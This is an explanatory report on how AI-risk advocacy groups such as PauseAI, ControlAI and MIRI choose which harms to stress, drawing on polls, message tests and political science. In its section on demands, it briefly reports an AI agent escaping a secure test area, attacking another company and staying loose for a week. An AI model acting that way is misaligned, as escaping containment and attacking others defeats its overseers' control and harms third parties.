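# How AI risk advocacy groups choose which harms to emphasise in public campaigns

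## The groups, the harms and the choice they face

AI risk advocacy groups campaign for limits on artificial intelligence because their members think it is dangerous. Some fear existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others work on near-term harms, which AI already causes or is likely to cause soon, such as fraud, job loss or harm to children. A group that can afford only one or two public campaigns has to decide which harm to present first.

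Suppose a group that fears AI could cause human extinction can pay for one campaign this year. It could campaign against deepfakes, the AI-made images, voices and videos that pass for real. Deepfakes have victims who can talk to reporters and legislators, but a ban on them would leave companies free to build the systems the group fears. It could instead join residents who oppose new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Those residents have already organised, but many of them worry about water and electricity and may have no view on extinction. Or it could campaign on extinction itself. Its request would then match its reasons, but it would have to win over a public that has mostly worried about other things.

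### Goal, demand, lead harm, secondary issue

An invented group, Handbrake, helps to separate four things that people often confuse. Its *primary goal*, the outcome it exists to bring about, is an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. No single parliament can grant that halt, so this year Handbrake asks the British government to require a licence before any company trains a model larger than today's largest. Requiring that licence is its *demand*, the specific act that campaigners ask of a government or company.

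Handbrake's posters show an office full of empty desks, because its volunteers hear about jobs at every door they knock on. Job loss is Handbrake's *lead harm*, the harm a campaign puts first in its public message. Handbrake also lends two members of staff to a parents' campaign for age limits on companion chatbots. Age limits would do nothing to slow superintelligence, but Handbrake's director backs them, partly from sympathy and mainly because the work brings meetings with MPs and a list of new supporters. Companion chatbots are therefore a *secondary issue*, one that a group campaigns on mainly because doing so may advance its primary goal.

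Whether a campaign moves Handbrake closer to a halt or only builds support depends on what the campaign demands. If Handbrake wins the licence it wants, it has moved towards the halt, whichever harm its posters emphasised. If the parents win their age limits, children may be safer, but Handbrake has gained only contacts and goodwill, which it still has to turn into progress towards the halt.

Humans in Control, a US grassroots organisation, does not expect voluntary company safeguards to be enough for the most serious AI risks. Yet it introduces itself to donors as a movement to protect children, families and communities, and mentions future generations only after them. Irreplaceable, a US group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions launched in August 2026, makes one demand in response to many harms. On the page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, it cites lost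 careers, surveillance, damage to the climate and the possible death of everyone as reasons for a freeze on AI.

### Groups that start from extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded it in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon concluded that nobody knew how to align such AI with human values, and the institute turned to research on that problem. Since 2023 MIRI has put much of its effort into addressing the public. Human extinction is the harm it emphasises most, and its primary goal is to prevent this by stopping AI development until someone has solved alignment.

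The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, but it often leads with harms closer to everyday life. In February 2026, it set aside up to $8 million for advertising and organising that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to its announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). The campaign's message was about jobs, family and children, and the announcement did not mention extinction.

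The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, does mostly research and training. It states its mission in the title of *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. Its main public intervention, a one-sentence statement in 2023, led with the risk of extinction.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its primary goal is to pause frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems) until developers can prove it safe and the public has democratic control of it. Its main demand is a treaty to enforce the pause. Members object to the label "anti-AI". PauseAI's *FAQ* says almost all existing AI would stay legal. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, has been a separate organisation since January 2024 and seeks the same treaty. Both groups usually lead with extinction, but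 the American group also accepts people with other worries. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, in the newsletter Transformer, reports its organising director, Felix de Simone, as saying that anyone who accepts the group's proposed solutions may join. Members therefore need not agree on which harm to put first.

ControlAI, which also began in 2023, grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up. It organises no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, describes its "inside game" of advertising and meetings with legislators. ControlAI's mission is to avert the extinction risk from superintelligence. It used to campaign on deepfakes, but since 2025 it has led with extinction risk.

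Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after PauseAI refused to let them break the law in protests. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, citing both extinction and mass job loss. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group removed both founders in 2025, and its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence.

Humans First and the Seismic Foundation are close to this movement, but they start from concerns the public already has. Humans First, active in the United States in 2026, brings together organisers from the left and the right. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, runs its left-wing coalitions. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* names Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, as his conservative counterpart.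 The group seeks AI legislation, including a Florida AI Bill of Rights that Governor Ron DeSantis proposed, and it leads with present harms. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy argued that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring people to a protest, but talk of extinction will not.

The Seismic Foundation does more research than protest. It surveys the public to learn which harms worry which people, and its stated aim is to make responsible AI a priority for people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

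These groups have closer ties and more conflict than their names suggest. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder. Elmore told Goldman of Stop AI's founders, "I kicked them out." ControlAI has publicly attacked Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the main funder of AI safety work.

### Groups that start from present harms

Other organisations came to AI from work on consumer rights, labour, the environment or civil liberties. For most of them, the lead harm is closely tied to the primary goal, because they campaign against a harm in order to end it.

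The AI Now Institute, a New York research group founded in 2017, studies the power of the companies that build AI. It publicised a "People's AI Action Plan", whose supporters want American AI to benefit the public before the industry. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates the automated systems that authorities and companies use to make decisions about people. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2021 after losing her job at Google over warnings about bias, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *33 Leaders Standing Up to Big Tech in the Age of A.I.* Food & Water Watch, a US environmental group founded in 2005, is concerned with AI because of data centres.

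Trade unions start with harms in the workplace. Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, backed the People's AI Action Plan, saying the industry was rushing to profit from patients' lives. Child-safety campaigners often start with one family's loss. Megan Garcia brought the first US lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and FLI quoted her when it launched its 2026 campaign. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and calls for democratic control of AI.

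The two kinds of group have become harder to tell apart. Food & Water Watch and National Nurses United joined Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026. So did Stop the AI Race, whose organisers want companies to stop competing to build ever more powerful systems.

### From the open letter to the walkouts

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, left Google to warn about existential risk. On 30 May CAIS released a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (reprinted in Zuckerman, *Statement on AI Risk*). People from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it.

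ControlAI flew a blimp over the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Around the same time, it campaigned against proposals to exempt the largest general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* ran from December 2023 to June 2024. PauseAI kept to its original subject and held protests in thirteen countries in May 2024.

Most people in AI safety still preferred private influence in those years, and they could point to results. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up a state institute to test models, and the EU passed its AI Act. But by late 2025 President Trump had rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to AI.

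That strengthened the case for appealing to the public, and several groups did so. ControlAI shifted its focus from single issues to superintelligence in March 2025. In June, PauseAI held its largest protest until then, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In September, activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) states that by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 30,000 people had used its online tools to contact their representatives.

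In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, said that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it was wrong to blame such violence on the mere existence of campaign groups and warned that ignoring the groups' concerns breeds resentment.

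Events in September 2026 changed the conditions for campaigners more than any campaign had. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must slow down, and Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. MIRI also says that more than a thousand AI company employees have called for a possible slowdown. Before then, campaigners who led with extinction had to overcome the suspicion that it was science fiction, but they could now quote the people building the systems.

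### Concern, salience and mobilisation

Campaigners often cite polls that show wide public worry about AI. These polls measure *concern*, which is how troubled people say they are when asked. *Salience* is how high they rank an issue among the problems they think matter. *Mobilisation* means getting people to act, by signing, writing, donating, protesting or voting. A person can tell a pollster that AI is frightening but still vote based on rent and hospitals, and not attend a protest march.

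Concern about AI is common. *On the Razor's Edge*, a 2025 survey by Seismic Foundation, found that people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those content with the present rules by three to one. It also found that existential risk came last among people's worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships, and Transformer reports that it came last in every demographic group. That ranking compares AI harms only with one another, so it does not measure salience, which is how AI ranks against issues such as the cost of living or crime. The survey was also taken a year before the events of September 2026.

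A campaign can draw attention to an issue even if the public dislikes the group behind it. Insulate Britain, a climate group, made itself unpopular by blocking major roads. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, nonetheless credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

Mobilisation is harder to get, and it depends on how much effort the act takes. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two people. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that in September 2026 tens of thousands signed up within days. Signing up takes a minute, and far fewer people marched. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at PauseAI's rally on 21 November at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* put that weekend's London march in the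 hundreds.

Protests drew fewer people in San Francisco, where many of the companies have their offices. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on 17 September, days after Amodei's and Altman's warnings. Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October reached 50 US cities and college campuses, but KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) again reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, some with signs about water and data centres. Elmore has suggested that PauseAI US protests draw small crowds because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

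Campaigning on a broader list of harms does not obviously draw more people. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug marched through London against surveillance, misinformation and data centres. Mills reported hundreds of demonstrators, no more than PauseAI had drawn two weeks earlier with its call for a moratorium on advanced AI. The two marches had different organisers and supporters, so comparing them cannot show which harms draw more people.

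## Fixing the goal and the demand before choosing the harm

A bigger march helps a campaign only if the person who can grant its demand takes notice of marches. Handbrake, the invented group that wants a licence for very large models, needs ministers to propose a law and MPs to pass it. Residents who want to keep out a data centre may need only a majority on the local council. Parents who want age checks on a chatbot can sometimes get them from the company that runs it, if bad publicity does the company enough damage. Councillors, ministers and executives have different things to lose, so a harm that worries one may not worry another.

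An organiser therefore has reason to set the goal first, then choose the demand, then identify who can grant it, and only then decide which harm to emphasise. Groups that follow this order can still disagree about why the people in power have not acted. ControlAI thinks most legislators have never heard the case for stopping superintelligence. PauseAI thinks a legislator can hear the case, believe it and still gain nothing by acting.

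### Informing lawmakers directly

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff contact every legislator they can, explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask for their public support. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, divides the work into four stages.

ControlAI first seeks attention, using advertisements to reach the public and cold emails to reach politicians. It then informs the public through articles and politicians through in-person briefings. The evidence Alfour shares most often is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. The third stage, persuasion, means getting people to care. Alfour calls it the easiest of the four, and ControlAI mostly skips it because it believes people who learn they might die need little convincing that it matters. The last stage, action, is difficult because a single legislator has little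 power and staff must find each one something useful to do.

If Alfour is right about persuasion, a group that fears extinction has little reason to lead with anything else. Policy specialists had told ControlAI that politicians could not safely discuss extinction or binding rules, and some recommended "current issues" instead. If a group takes this advice, its reasons no longer match its demand, and Alfour thinks the problem it is trying to solve does not exist. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, also wants to keep to one subject to avoid helping build a coalition against technology in general, which might go on to ban much else.

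ControlAI began emailing British legislators in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150, and 112 supported its campaign. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports 125 supporters by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. Of these supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work. Among legislators who did not already support the campaign, roughly half signed after a meeting.

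That rate may not hold for the next hundred. Legislators who agree to meet an unknown group about human extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the request. Miotti expects support to compound, since each supporter makes the next meeting easier to get. Figures from abroad offer some sign of this. In August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* listed more than 30 Canadian supporters and more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries. Growth seems to have slowed in Britain, where Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July. By then, though, ControlAI had shifted some of its effort from collecting names to getting supporters to act.

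A critic who went through the February list counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest of the names were peers or members of the devolved legislatures. The critic compared this with an early day motion, a formal statement that MPs can sign but that the Commons hardly ever debates. The motion, dated 3 February, called on the government to restrict AI chatbots so that children could use them only where they were safe and age-appropriate. It had 33 signatures. The critic argued that if so many MPs will sign a motion like that, getting 35 to sign another statement of worry about AI is no great achievement.

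The critic also looked up five of the MPs on ControlAI's list. One, Ben Lake, had made a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres.

Alfour replied that the figures were relevant to a narrower question, which was whether experts were right that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction. More than a hundred politicians had now signed a statement about it, so Alfour concluded that the experts were wrong. Alfour added that the critic had ignored the 150 briefings and two debates in the House of Lords that January. The critic thought the debates mattered little because the Lords discuss five to ten issues every working day and have little power.

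Alfour is right on the narrow point, and the motion on chatbots even supports it. An unfamiliar warning about extinction drew about as many MPs as child safety, which few politicians would hesitate to support. But this also suggests that MPs give up very little by signing.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also commits signatories to very little. They note that prominent scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had already promised for the most powerful systems. The statement does not mention a halt, so an MP could sign it hoping for compulsory testing and later consistently vote against a ban. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would include guardrails, formal recognition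 of the threat, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, and a government could do most of that without halting anything.

Requests that are harder to meet are a better test of a campaign. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, co-sponsored by 11 MPs. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last-resort power for a minister to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Sobel later urged the House of Lords to take the idea forward in a PoliticsHome article.

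In September Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. That is about three-quarters as many MPs and peers as had backed the much milder statement in May. Even if the two lists overlap only in part, support did not collapse when ControlAI asked for the ban it actually wanted.

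The government still refused. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. As Pinsent Masons point out, bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support, so ControlAI most needed the support of ministers, whom it had met least. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

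lgonza also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it had recruited legislators unusually fast for its size. (lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and says so.) Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, needed about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, and its bill has not become law. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in 2005, did get a law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, so the Big Ask had an easier start than ControlAI. Still, it had something that ControlAI's briefings cannot supply, which is a large number of voters asking their own MPs for the same thing.

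### Building a constituency

PauseAI wants to supply those voters. It calls them a constituency, meaning people who care about an issue and whom politicians can see and count. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes explain the idea through an imagined meeting in Brussels. An expert from ControlAI gives a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. She more or less believes it but does nothing. Acting would mean spending political capital, taking on an industry that her own government is courting, and moving before her colleagues do. None of her voters has mentioned the subject, and she tells herself that they would have if it mattered that much.

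Da Rui and Fournes then suppose that, for six months before the meeting, voters have been telling her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election. The briefing is the same, but now she can defend acting on it. They say something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

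Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market, but one who loses money alone also loses clients. Politicians who speak early about an unfamiliar danger take the second kind of risk, and a visible movement reduces it. This is also why da Rui and Fournes do not mind if supporters write clumsy letters. The expert has already made the argument, and the letters add evidence that voters care, so their number and consistency matter more than their style.

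PauseAI makes a single demand because it needs to be consistent. Da Rui and Fournes say they would drop the pause if a better way to prevent catastrophe appeared, but a movement cannot unite behind a list of qualified options. The same reasoning limits the choice of harm. An MP who receives a hundred letters about water bills and a hundred about extinction will not learn that two hundred voters want a treaty unless every writer asks for it. PauseAI US accepts members with other worries on this condition.

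Da Rui and Fournes wrote to raise money, and one politician's remark is weak evidence. A politician who does not want to act can ask for more public support as a polite way of saying no. PauseAI's constituency is also small. Its rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people by Mills's estimate, fewer than two people per seat in the House of Commons. Letters have also had modest results so far. According to lgonza, British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which won the campaign an estimated five to ten parliamentary supporters. PauseAI could answer that its claim is about what politicians do after they agree, and that counting new supporters does not test that. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, argues for a different reason against building a popular movement at all.

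In practice, briefing politicians and making them willing to act overlap. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) records more than 160,000 messages from constituents to British and American lawmakers. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Da Rui and Fournes see briefing as mainly ControlAI's job, and their own as making politicians willing to act on it. A group with money for only one of these still has to judge whether its target lacks information or a reason to act. Someone who has never heard of superintelligence needs the briefing, while someone who already agrees, as Bricmont did, needs a reason to act.

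### When public attention changes policy

PauseAI's argument depends on the claims that organised interests usually get their way and that public attention can stop them. Political scientists have studied both.

The best-known evidence for the first is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy and checked whether the government made each change. Then they compared the wishes of average-income and affluent citizens with the positions of major interest groups. When they considered all three together, affluent citizens and organised groups had substantial influence, and average citizens had almost none.

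Other researchers dispute how much this proves. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page accept that average citizens often get the policy they want, but say this happens mostly when richer people want it too.

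A more basic problem for campaigners is that the main comparison in Gilens and Page does not separate issues that voters followed closely from issues they ignored. It therefore cannot show whether drawing more public attention to an issue would help.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that expertise and access help business most when an issue's public salience is low. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and managers generally got the rules they wanted. They knew more than the politicians did, they had good lobbyists, and politicians lost no votes by deferring to them. Newspapers and voters did follow executive pay, and managers found it much harder to control the outcome there.

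The 530 ministerial meetings in Britain look like quiet politics in this sense. Senator Bernie Sanders seems to have wanted public debate in the United States when he introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quoted him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

Public attention does not guarantee a win, however. Lisa Kastner's *Business lobbying under salience* (2018) describes how financial firms fought a proposed European tax on financial transactions while the public was watching, and EU governments never agreed on the tax. Culpepper later argued, with Kathleen Thelen in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), that technology companies can count on customers who value their services and will resent politicians who threaten them. A campaign that draws attention to AI may therefore rouse opposition from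 people who like their chatbots. A group that demanded the withdrawal of today's models would have no protection from this opposition, but PauseAI has some because its pause would leave almost all existing AI legal.

Voters gain influence only on the issue they are watching. If they are angry about chatbots and children, ministers will have to act on that, but the training of new models can still get as little public attention as before.

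### Which harms support which demands

The table below shows whether granting each of five demands would reduce each of five harms. "Yes" means it would do so directly, "partly" means it would do so only under some further condition, and "no" means it would do little or nothing to reduce the harm. The entries don't reflect how popular each demand is.

| Demand | Extinction | Job loss | Deepfakes and fraud | Harm to children | Water and power use |
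|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to superintelligence | Yes | Partly: today's AI would keep replacing workers | No | No | No |
| Testing before release | Partly: if regulators can block a dangerous model | No | Partly: if the tests cover misuse | Yes, if the tests cover chatbots | No |
| Incident reporting | Partly: as a warning of worse to come | No | Yes, by exposing new methods | Yes, by exposing unsafe products | No |
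| Limits on companion chatbots | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Data-centre moratorium | Partly: if companies cannot build elsewhere | Partly: if it slows the use of AI | No | No | Yes |

Extinction is the only harm that directly justifies demanding a halt. Voters worried only about fraud would have little reason to support the Sanders bill.

Testing before release and incident reporting appeal to people with several different worries, which suits a group that wants broad support, but they do less to prevent extinction. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an AI agent had escaped from a secure area during testing and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A rule requiring testing before release would not have stopped this, because the attack happened during testing. Incident reporting would have been of limited help, because OpenAI could not have reported the escape until it noticed it. Ahmed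 writes that the agent had reportedly been loose for a week by then.

A group that picks a popular cause can most easily end up making the wrong demand when that cause is harm to children. If the government granted everything in the motion that 33 MPs signed, every company could still go on training more powerful models. A group that wants a halt might even find its task harder, because ministers could then say they had acted on AI.

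Data centres raise a similar problem. A resident who worries about water may be content if the developer installs better cooling or builds in the next county, but neither change would slow AI development.

Job loss is a harder case because none of the five demands addresses it well. People who fear for their jobs might more naturally ask for retraining, better redundancy pay or a tax on companies that replace staff. This is a weakness in Handbrake's campaign, because its posters show empty desks but a licence for models larger than today's would not restore jobs already lost to today's models. If the government responded with a retraining fund, many people who had signed up because of the posters could reasonably feel that they had won. Handbrake could reduce this risk by putting the licence on the poster and explaining that the next generation of models might replace far more people than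 this one. Supporters who joined for that reason would be less likely to leave if the government offered a retraining fund.

Once campaigners have fixed their demand, they can also adapt the harm they emphasise to the person who must grant that demand. When Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, he warned MPs of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize control of infrastructure, rather than dwelling on the death of everyone. He said the country needed to take back control. National security was the one area in which ministers had said they might act, and the bill still called for a ban. But ministers who accept the security argument could reject the ban and choose a kill switch, which would let them shut down a dangerous system only after someone had built it.

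## Testing which harms move people to act

Sobel knew which danger was likely to interest ministers, but a group that wants thousands of strangers to sign a petition knows less about its audience. Its own members are a poor guide because they were unusually ready to campaign about AI, so the harm that first drew them in may not move other people.

An advocacy group can poll people on how worried they are about each harm, ask them to choose between messages, or show different messages to different people and compare what they do next. It can also run competing messages in its real advertising. These methods can produce different results because people may worry about a harm without finding a message about it persuasive, or find the message persuasive without signing a petition.

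### What polls can tell an organiser

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 60% were concerned about AI disrupting human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The paper also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it could stir up political chaos.

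Figures like these are a poor basis for choosing a lead harm. Respondents can say they are worried about every item on a list without giving anything up, so most harms attract a majority. A three-point difference between relationships and jobs is almost no help in predicting which would draw a large protest. The same Seismic survey also found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the problems that matter.

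Polls are more useful for tracking change, provided the pollster asks the same question each time. Two accounts of Seismic's findings conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. A technology entrepreneur's 2026 essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, states that Seismic found this concern had dropped from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, describe it as steady at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey.

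The paper's own account is safer. It describes a single round of fieldwork, and measuring a two-year fall requires two rounds with the same question. The paper also argues that extinction messages do not work. A halving of concern during three years of such messages would have been its best evidence, so there was every reason to report one. The lower figure may come from comparing two differently worded questions, and campaigners on either side should not repeat it unless they can produce both questions.

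A later poll also suggests that a collapse in public concern is unlikely. In September 2026, when Amodei and Altman issued their warnings, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). This does not prove a 13-point rise since the earlier poll, because Quinnipiac surveyed only Americans and asked about survival rather than control. Still, groups that fear extinction need not assume that the public finds the idea absurd.

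British opinion of AI in general has changed slowly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of adults who see more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. About 2,000 people answered the later poll. If the earlier one was a similar size, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points, so the real shift may be very small.

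### Forcing people to choose

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Because people can worry about everything, the researchers used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), a survey method that ranks items by having people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling from small sets. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each, and every question showed four randomly chosen messages.

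A fairly small survey gives a lot of data this way. The respondents answered 1,063 × 15 = 15,945 questions between them. With four messages in each, that makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. The simplest way to score a message is then:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

Scores range from −1, for a message people always picked as worst, to 1, for one they always picked as best. Suppose people saw a message about jobs 3,540 times and picked it as best 1,300 times and as worst 592 times (the pick counts are invented). It would score (1,300 − 592) ÷ 3,540 = 0.2. With so many showings, chance would normally move a score by only a few hundredths.

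Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, so campaigners could be less particular about their wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst of four, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

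Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it came last in every group. People over 65 responded most to messages about children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

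The ranking is good evidence of which messages people prefer, but much weaker evidence of what they would do. Respondents must pick one message as best and one as worst in every question, so the numbers of "best" and "worst" picks are equal and the 18 scores average about zero, whatever people think of the messages. A theme could therefore come last even if all 18 messages were strong enough to make respondents sign a petition, or first even if none were. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but a MaxDiff survey can only show that it is less compelling than the other five themes.

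Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages was about an AI that seemed like a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that without it, the theme's average would have risen to zero, the middle of the scale. A different writer might have produced a better message about therapy, or about extinction. The authors reply that theme mattered more than style in their results, and that jobs and children came out ahead however they presented them. They accept that they tested only a tiny part of what a campaigner might say.

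People are also bad at predicting their own reactions. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field experiment that randomly assigned Facebook users different advertisements in the week before a local Extinction Rebellion talk. People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but urgent appeals to act did better when the advertisements ran. The polite ones might well have scored higher in a MaxDiff survey.

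Trippenbach and colleagues also used Seismic's five-country survey to work out which groups campaigners should approach. Respondents had placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales (principal component analysis), then used a statistical model to sort people with similar positions into 20 clusters. They recommend two of these to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a great deal, fear for their own jobs and protest more often than average. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and better off, sign petitions and worry more about future generations than about their own work.

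These clusters come from a separate survey, so the case for approaching Urbanites about jobs rests on their stated worries. World Guardians may be the more interesting group for an organisation that fears extinction. They already take part in politics, and they worry about AI's existential risks alongside others, such as climate change.

### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the low ranking. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. If so, a slogan about everyone dying would attract attention but be rejected almost at once.

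People also tend to underestimate anything that grows by multiplying, which is called exponential growth bias. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times its original size after a year, but someone who expects it to grow by the same amount each month as it did in the first will guess 13 times. Warnings that AI could soon speed up its own development depend on this kind of growth, so they can sound far-fetched even to a careful listener.

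They also cite the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better and engage with it more readily when they can relate it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but many people have lost a job, and any parent can imagine losing a child.

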